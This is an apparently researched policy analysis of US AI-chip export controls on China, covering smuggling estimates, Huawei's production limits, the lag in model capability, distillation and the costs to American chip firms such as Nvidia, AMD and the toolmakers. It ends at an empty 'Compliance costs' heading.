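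China has never faced a complete cutoff. Washington changed the rules almost every year, smugglers evaded them, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could usually rent access abroad to advanced chips they could not buy. The available evidence therefore reflects the effects of incomplete controls.

IFP, an American think tank, estimated what would happen if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its Blackwell chips. It found that Chinese laboratories could build supercomputers as powerful as American ones, and that a cluster for training models would cost them only about 20 percent more than one built from Nvidia's best chips. By this estimate, the rules greatly limit what Chinese developers can buy. It is harder to estimate how much better their models would be with these chips.

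The evidence on military use is the weakest. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has traced restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Some Chinese universities do military research, but a purchase alone does not show what the chips were for. A military laboratory might need a few thousand chips, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands. Controls that reduce China's total supply are poorly suited to stopping the military, which would get priority for the remaining chips. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, so the army can download them.

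### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it undervalues chips such as the H20.

The United States is far ahead of China in AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made there. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, a larger share than it has of computing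 power, so its chips are much slower on average.

In spring 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count everything Chinese companies could use, including chips they rent in other countries. The estimates below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
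| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, also came to about 2.8 million. The analyst who made it warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

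Rented chips are the largest entry in the table and one of the least certain. Their distance from engineers in China matters little for training large models, because the heavy data traffic runs between chips in the same building. ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that they are much use for training, citing the signal delay between China and foreign data centers. China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one reader replied. If the estimate is roughly right, the remote-access rule of November 2026 threatens more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

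### Smuggled chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both statements. The quantity smuggled remains in dispute.

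Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, discounts that figure for allegations that may be false, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by their likely sales. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

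Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which could plausibly be from 10 to 80 percent. The trend is clearer, since Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024. One estimate is that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips in those two years. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that this many chips would fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

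The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to establish where chips went. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

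There is better physical evidence in a case involving Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors charged one of its co-founders in March 2026. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers apparently belong to a drone distributor supplied by part of a company that sells alcohol online. Moonshot disputes the documents.

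SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger total, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, excluding those Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, which would raise the number of H100-equivalents. The result is above Epoch AI's median but could still fall within its range. The SemiAnalysis figure was published in November, so it presumably also covers much of 2026.

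The 1.5 gigawatt figure comes from a commercial database that follows chips from factory to buyer, and outsiders cannot check it. Nanos and colleagues have published some supporting evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in the Chinese figures but not as a Taiwanese export to China.

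That mismatch alone proves little, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence. Units on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which only AI servers could explain. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. A high price does not show that a shipment was illegal, since some H200s entered China under license that year. But under the January 2026 terms, licensed H200s should have come from the United States.

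Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar pattern in earlier years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Together, the two analyses are good evidence that smuggling is a multibillion-dollar business. They are much weaker evidence for the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, especially because SemiAnalysis believes that the largest flow is reexported from the United States.

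### Huawei and the shortage of memory

China can also make its own chips, and the controls on memory and factory equipment matter most for that production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The most powerful Ascend has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

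The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Huawei had also evaded the controls to stockpile over 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon made by TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Much of Huawei's recent growth therefore came from foreign parts.

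Epoch AI expects the stored memory to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips use Chinese HBM, and half of the total use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times its 2028 domestic supply in smuggled HBM, its output would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

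China's shortage of advanced factory equipment will take longer to fix. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made replacements for those machines until after 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

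Predictions about Chinese chips deserve some caution. In August 2023, despite years of tightening controls, Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose advanced 7-nanometer-class processor was made by SMIC. Two weeks later Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing. SMIC has since refined its methods, but its most advanced process in mass production is still in the 7-nanometer class. The controls did not stop China from making good chips, but so far they have limited how many it can make and kept it from making the most advanced ones.

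Huawei compensates by connecting many chips into one system. Even so, its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Huawei's software is also harder to use than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Few other cases link the chip shortage so directly to problems with a specific Chinese model.

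### The gap between models

China lags much less in models than in chips. Most comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing countries, but in late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag in days by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

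When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so its length depends partly on when one measures it. Lags on the day of release are easier to compare. DeepSeek-R1's was 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3's was 95 days in the summer of 2026. Nothing in these three figures suggests that Chinese developers are falling further behind, although the American share of new computing power has grown.

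Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Its figure here comes from Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier study of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

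| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models, whose developers may have trained them on similar questions. Lambert (2026), in *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026*, thinks Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, and that closed models are more dependable in unfamiliar situations. But he is surprised that the closed models' lead has not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have. These comparisons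 leave out unreleased models, so the lag between the laboratories themselves may be longer.

A company with fewer chips can build a better model than one with more. Amazon, which has no trouble buying chips, makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. This comparison does not show that chips are unimportant, because the American companies with the strongest models mostly keep them closed.

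A chip shortage may limit how many people can use a model before it affects the model's test scores. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to its server limit in 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity. A company that turns customers away loses revenue and user feedback. It also has to choose between serving current users and training its next model, so the harm from the shortage may appear only later.

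### Distillation

Distillation, in which a Chinese company trains its model on answers from an American company's model, is one reason the gap between the two countries' models can be smaller than the gap between their chips. The American company's chips produce those answers, so restricting chip exports does not prevent distillation. The Chinese company still needs chips for its own training, but it can skip some of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

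On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard and not illegal in itself, and American developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing products, so the American complaint is about taking the answers without permission.

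Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI progress. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

The pattern of lags fits either account. A company that distills must wait for the American model to come out, which would keep it a few months behind, as would studying competitors' products and publications. Distillation could explain why open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones, since copied answers may help most with familiar kinds of questions. It cannot explain all of the Chinese companies' progress, because Chinese engineers have also published efficient methods of training and running models that American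 companies now use.

If Chinese models are close to American ones mostly because of distillation, the small gap is weak evidence against chip controls. Chinese companies would then depend on American models as well as American chips, and they would find it hard to take the lead because they would have no stronger model to copy.

### Whether controls caused the drive for self-reliance

China set out to replace foreign chips before the US controls began, although Huang and other critics argue that denying China chips led it to develop its own. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and a 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which influenced some of what happened before general restrictions on AI chips began in October 2022.

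The controls shifted Chinese demand toward Huawei. A Chinese company that could buy Nvidia's H100s had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and less reliable software. When companies could no longer buy H100s, Huawei gained customers who found the faults and paid for improvements. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-center AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose 86 percent in a year, to 572,000 chips, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

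Market share exaggerates Huawei's progress, however. A company can gain share because its competitor has to leave, and Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that developers of the most advanced Chinese models still prefer Nvidia for training. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened, and says scarcity probably encouraged more efficient models. The timing supports that account, but Beijing was also promoting domestic chips throughout the period.

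The Chinese government's limits on permitted imports are more revealing. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted them. It did much the same with the H200. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, almost a year after President Trump approved the sales. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing had let in some but had not approved large-scale imports.

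The chips in Hong Kong, counted as one H100-equivalent each, equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. China was turning away this computing power while its developers were short of it, which suggests that American restrictions were not the only reason for its self-reliance policy.

Huang's defenders can reply that Beijing has learned not to depend on a supplier that Washington might cut off again. That is plausible, and it would mean the controls keep encouraging self-reliance even after officials relax them. But it also weakens the case for selling more chips now, because Beijing can limit the sales that are supposed to keep Huawei small. Renting may have been the better way to keep Chinese developers on American chips. Patel and colleagues point out that the United States can monitor how developers use rented chips and end their access almost instantly, but they claim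 only that renting makes China "even slightly" less motivated to use its own chips.

### How long a delay

The controls have almost certainly reduced the quality and quantity of chips in China. They caused only part of the shortage in 2026, because Beijing also kept out chips that China could have imported. But foreign restrictions are the main cause of the shortages of HBM and lithography machines, and these shortages limit what Huawei can make, whatever Beijing decides about Nvidia.

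For models, the evidence is consistent with a delay of several months or almost no delay. If the Chinese industry had as many chips as the American one, it might have caught up or gone ahead by now, or it might still be a few months behind because it was learning from American models. Dario Amodei expects the advantage from AI that does AI research to build up over several generations of models, so today's results don't refute him.

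The next year should provide a better test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an industry newsletter, describes the American government and AI companies moving against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at once in November 2026, and the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. If Chinese models stay three or four months behind even with all three routes mostly closed, the case for tight controls will be much weaker.

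## What lost sales do to American research and jobs

American companies bear part of the cost of the controls, whatever the effect on Chinese AI. Critics of tight controls argue that when controls block sales, companies earn less profit, so they spend less on research and employ fewer people. Research produces the next generation of products, so a company that cuts it may lose more sales later.

Huang's point about spreading the cost of a chip design over many customers applies to factories too. According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, American chip companies spent nearly $50 billion on factories, equipment and other capital in 2022, and they have to recover that money from the chips they sell.

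### Where the chain can break

An export control costs a company nothing if another customer buys the chip at the same price, and little if the company would not have made the sale anyway. The Chinese government has kept out most of the H200s that the US government was willing to license, so American law did not cause those lost sales.

Lower profit doesn't always lead to less research. A company with plenty of cash can keep its laboratories running by paying less to shareholders, but one that depends on loans may have to cut research.

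When an American chip company loses staff, the country does not always lose the same number of jobs. An engineer who leaves one American chip company may join another. Some of the jobs may have been abroad, since most large chip companies employ people in many countries.

### One company, with and without other buyers

Suppose a company can make 1 million AI chips a year. It sells each one for $10,000 and spends $4,000 making it. Chinese customers buy 200,000 of them. The company spends 20 percent of its revenue on research and $1 billion on other overheads. The government then bans sales to China.

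| | Before the ban | After, if nobody else wants the chips | After, if other buyers are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue minus production costs | $6 billion | $4.8 billion | $6 billion |
| Research, at 20 percent of revenue | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| Operating profit | $3 billion | $2.2 billion | $3 billion |

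If nobody else wants the chips, the company loses $2 billion in revenue but saves $800 million in production costs, so it is $1.2 billion worse off. To keep research at 20 percent of revenue, it would have to cut research by $400 million. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and office space, that is 1,000 jobs. But managers decide how much of the loss from the ban to take out of research, and they could leave the research budget alone and accept an operating profit of $1.8 billion.

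Now suppose customers outside China want 1.2 million chips, more than the company can make. It sells them the 200,000 chips that would have gone to China, and its revenue, research and staff stay the same. Even if it had to cut the price of those chips by 5 percent, it would lose only $100 million.

That protection lasts only as long as the shortage, so a control can seem free for years and then become expensive. If the company expands to 1.5 million chips a year and demand outside China stays at 1.2 million, it will have spare chips that Chinese customers would have bought, and the ban will again cost it $1.2 billion a year.

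### The New York Fed study

The best measurements come from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by four economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They studied what happened to American companies after BIS restricted exports to one of their Chinese customers. Most of the restrictions were additions to the Entity List, but the study also covers BIS's lists of military end users and of foreign parties it has been unable to verify.

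The researchers used a database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of 92 restricted Chinese companies. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to restricted companies. Recessions and general tariffs would have affected both groups, so the comparison removes much of their effect. The researchers followed the companies from three years before each restriction to three years after it.

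| Outcome | Effect on affected suppliers | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share price over about 20 days | 2.5 percent below what market movements predicted | 156 affected suppliers, 2010–2022 |
| Revenue | Down 8.6 percent | 655 companies, 126 of them affected, 2007–2022 |
| Profit before interest and taxes | Down by 25 percent of its average | Same companies |
| Employees | Down 6.6 percent | Same companies |
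| Capital spending | No significant fall | Same companies |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest rates and shorter terms | 331 borrowers, 71 of them affected, 2012–2023 |

The suppliers gave up more business than the law required. They became 50 to 75 percent more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed at least 60 percent fewer relationships with new ones. Some may have feared that these customers would pass goods to a restricted company, or that BIS would list them next. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

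The study's best-known figure is a loss of $130 billion in market value. The economists calculated it by multiplying the average loss per supplier, $857 million, by the number of affected suppliers. The figure adds up investors' reactions to restrictions over 12 years. It is not an annual loss of income, and investors may have overestimated or underestimated the harm.

These results support the argument that lost sales lead to lower profit and fewer jobs. They provide much less evidence about innovation, because the economists did not measure research spending. The closest outcome they measured, capital spending, did not fall significantly. The economists take this as a sign that companies kept their long-term plans and adjusted by cutting staff. But chip design companies invest mainly in their engineers, so some of the lost jobs could have been in research.

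The study is also an imperfect guide to American employment. It compares affected suppliers with unaffected ones, so it cannot measure how many of the lost jobs reappeared at an American competitor. Company accounts usually count employees worldwide, so some of the jobs behind the 6.6 percent figure may have been in Asia or Europe.

The harm to profit and employment may look larger because the economists used a case only if a customer's first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This rule excluded 17 of the 156 cases. They report similar but less precise results when they put those cases back.

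A bigger problem is that the company accounts end in 2022. They mostly reflect restrictions on particular customers, such as Huawei, and hardly any of the effect of the chip thresholds that BIS introduced that October. They also predate the boom in demand for AI chips. The finding that suppliers could not replace their Chinese customers may still hold for a maker of industrial electronics, but it does not describe Nvidia in 2026 well.

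CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, which defends the controls in a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the four economists, accepts that they reduce profits but argues that American companies' position relative to foreign ones matters more. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign companies fill the Chinese orders and help China build products that later displace American ones. This is a good argument for bringing allies into the controls, but it doesn't refute the estimated job losses. Crosignani and colleagues also cite a theoretical model in which broad semiconductor restrictions could leave the United States better off overall, so a policy can hurt the companies it affects and still benefit the country.

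### Projections from the industry and its allies

Most of the much larger numbers cited in Washington are projections of what would follow from an assumed loss of sales.

*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), by the consulting firm BCG, is the most influential study of lost chip sales to China. It divided the chip market into 32 product lines and estimated how much of China's demand non-US suppliers could meet. It found established suppliers outside the United States for more than 70 percent of that demand. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members sell chips to China, commissioned the study, though BCG took full responsibility for the conclusions.

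BCG considered one scenario in which the Entity List restrictions of the time stayed in place and another in which the United States banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. The table's last column gives the industry's actual results for 2024, which ITIF, a Washington think tank, took from SIA publications.

| American chip companies | 2018 | Projection if restrictions stayed | Projection under a complete ban | Actual, 2024 |
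|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $318 billion |
| Share of world market | 48 percent | 40 percent | 30 percent | 50.4 percent |
| Research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $56.2 billion |

BCG expected most of the damage within three to five years, including the loss of 15,000 to 40,000 skilled jobs. It wrote that lower revenue would "inevitably" bring severe cuts to research. The government then tightened controls several times, but revenue and research spending both grew by about 40 percent. The growth began before the AI boom. BCG and SIA's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) put American chip companies' sales at $258 billion in 2021.

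The record contradicts BCG's warning that such restrictions would push the American industry into a downward spiral, but it does not prove that the restrictions were harmless. The pandemic increased demand for electronics, and AI later increased demand for the most expensive chips. Without any controls, American companies might have grown more. BIS also licensed many sales to Huawei and other listed companies, so the restrictions were looser in practice than on paper.

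Besides its forecast, BCG reported that revenue at leading American chip companies fell by a median of 4 to 9 percent in each of the three quarters after the restrictions on Huawei in May 2019. Unlike the New York Fed study, this comparison has no control group. Memory prices had collapsed, and worldwide chip sales fell by about 12 percent that year, so many of these companies would have lost revenue anyway.

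The most detailed recent projection is ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), which names no outside sponsor. It asks what would happen if American companies lost all their chip sales to China, and its method takes four steps:

1. China bought $151.3 billion worth of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7 percent of them. A complete break would therefore cost those companies about $77 billion.
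2. American chip companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. Applying that share to the lost sales gives a cut of about $14 billion.
3. The industry had $318 billion in revenue and about 345,000 American employees, or one job for every $920,000. Dividing the lost sales by that figure gives about 83,000 jobs.
4. SIA estimates that each chip job supports 5.7 others in the American economy, which adds almost 500,000 more.

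ITIF's calculation rests on two untested assumptions: that nobody else would buy the chips China would have bought, and that companies would cut research and staff in proportion to lost revenue. ITIF says it used a straight-line relationship because it could not determine how strongly employment responds to sales.

That relationship can fail badly, as it does for Nvidia. The company's annual revenue rose by $155 billion between the fiscal years ending in January 2024 and January 2026. ITIF's formula implies that this increase should have created about 168,000 jobs, more than four times the roughly 36,000 people Nvidia employed worldwide in January 2025. A company that designs expensive chips and pays others to make them can gain or lose billions of dollars in sales without changing its staff much.

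The New York Fed results also suggest a milder response. Among the affected suppliers, employment fell by about three-quarters as much as revenue in percentage terms. If that ratio held for a complete break with China, ITIF's estimate of 83,000 jobs would fall to about 64,000. However, companies might respond differently to such a large shock, and they might cut more deeply if they thought they had lost the market permanently.

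ITIF also assumes that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market for every kind of chip, which it acknowledges is untrue. It therefore estimates a loss of $20 billion in memory chips, although South Korean companies dominate that business. More importantly, the United States has not banned all chip sales to China. ITIF's scenario for restrictions on listed companies, which assumes a 10 percent loss of Chinese sales, is closer to actual policy. In that scenario, the losses are about $8 billion in sales, $1 billion in research and 8,000 industry jobs, a tenth of the headline numbers.

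The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, projected in 2021 that ending chip sales to China would cost $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. Its fact sheet and ITIF's report both cite the BCG study. Because the three projections share sources and assumptions, their broad agreement adds little evidence for any of them.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia has lost more Chinese business to the controls than any other American AI company. After the US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 chips in stock and supplies it had promised to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

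The charge equaled about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. It was so large because Nvidia had slowed the chip down to satisfy earlier rules, and customers who could buy faster chips had little use for it. A company that designs a chip for a restricted market risks a loss it could avoid by selling the same chip to everyone.

The effect on Nvidia's full-year results was modest. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 75.0 to 71.1 percent. It attributes the fall partly to the H20 and partly to the switch to newer Blackwell systems. Net income still rose 65 percent to $120.1 billion.

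After the H20 restrictions, Nvidia also lowered the revenue targets that determine its executives' pay, cutting the highest from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue*. That suggests the company expected to lose a great deal of business. Its revenue then reached $215.9 billion, well above the original target, because customers elsewhere bought so much.

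Research spending grew as well, though more slowly than sales:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 14.2 percent |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 9.9 percent |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 8.6 percent |

The shares in the last column come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in two years, although the shares alone could suggest that it was neglecting research. Spending kept rising in the quarter to April 2026, reaching $6.3 billion, compared with $4.0 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). Its workforce also grew, from about 29,600 in January 2024 to about 36,000 a year later, while the tighter chip rules of October 2023 were in force.

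Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. The company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week. This forecast excludes China (Wraight, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, 2026), meaning that it assumes no Chinese revenue from data-center computing products (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

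Nvidia does not seem short of money for research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, about three times its operating expenses, which include research. Jensen Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. If Nvidia won all of it and spent 8.6 percent of the revenue on research, its research budget would rise by $4.3 billion a year, less than a sixth of what it returned to shareholders in that quarter.

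Chinese customers are most valuable to Nvidia as insurance against a fall in American demand, which could happen quickly. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, secwatch.observer reports. Those commitments make sense if customers keep buying everything Nvidia can make. If American demand fell, Nvidia would have unsold chips that it could not easily offer to China, and its losses could be far larger than they were on the H20.

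Research can also suffer if Chinese programmers move to Huawei's software, because Nvidia would lose their unpaid help in improving its own. Nvidia reports that more than half its engineers work on software and that over 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools. Losing the Chinese programmers' help may do more harm than the lost revenue, but nobody has measured that harm.

### AMD and the toolmakers

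AMD, a smaller competitor of Nvidia, had a similar experience in 2025. When the government required export licenses for AMD's MI308 chip, the company told investors to expect charges of up to $800 million. Its revenue still rose by about a third that year, to nearly $35 billion, and its research spending rose from about $6.5 billion to $8 billion. AMD also recovered part of the loss by later selling some of the chips to China.

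Companies that make chip factory equipment are more exposed to lost sales. A toolmaker can sell a machine only to someone who is building or expanding a factory, and in recent years China has built a large share of the world's new chip factories. If a Chinese order falls through, the toolmaker may have no other buyers waiting. For these companies, the example with unsold chips is often more realistic.

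Lam Research, a California toolmaker, estimated in October 2022 that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue the following year. In January 2023 it announced that it would cut about 1,300 jobs, or 7 percent of its staff. The controls may have contributed to the cuts, as may a sharp drop in spending at the same time by memory-chip makers, which were among Lam's most important customers. Lam did not say in its announcement how many of the job cuts were due to each cause, and an outsider could not reliably estimate this.

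In October 2025, Applied Materials estimated that the rule extending restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies would reduce its revenue by $600 million over the next fiscal year, about 2 percent of its annual sales. Three weeks later, it announced that it would cut 4 percent of its workforce, roughly 1,400 people, citing automation and geographic shifts in its business. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule the next month. Estimates of the jobs lost to export controls could include all of these cuts or none of them.

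### Cloud companies and AI developers

The remote-access rule of November 2026 affects sales of computing as well as chips. Nanos and colleagues report that the American server makers Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related data-center projects.

The $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues derive from trade statistics does not measure canceled cloud contracts, and much of the trade it covers appears to have been smuggling. Losing an illegal sale still costs the seller money, but it would be odd to count that as a cost of export controls the way one would count a lost legal sale.

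Many of the affected data centers belong to companies in Malaysia or elsewhere in the region, so those companies and their lenders will bear much of the immediate loss of cloud business. Dell and Super Micro can send servers to other customers as long as AI chips remain scarce. American cloud companies may even gain business because they are exempt in the five newly restricted countries.

AI developers risk losing permission to sell a product they have already built. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) describes the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 as it prepared to go public. The company warned investors that its political positions might lead parts of the government to single it out through investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions or action on its employees' visas. A license requirement like the one in June would fit that description,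 although the warning concerns political retaliation in general.

Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the filing, or an average of $90 million a day. At that rate, losing all sales for 18 days would cost it about $1.6 billion in revenue. The June order probably cost Anthropic much less, because customers could still use its older models and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. A similar order against a model that customers had built into their work would do more damage.

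Demand from Anthropic also helps explain why the chip companies have done so well without China. Its commitments for chips and data centers could total about $1 trillion through 2045. As long as American AI developers buy on that scale, Nvidia can keep its suppliers busy without Chinese customers.

### Compliance costs

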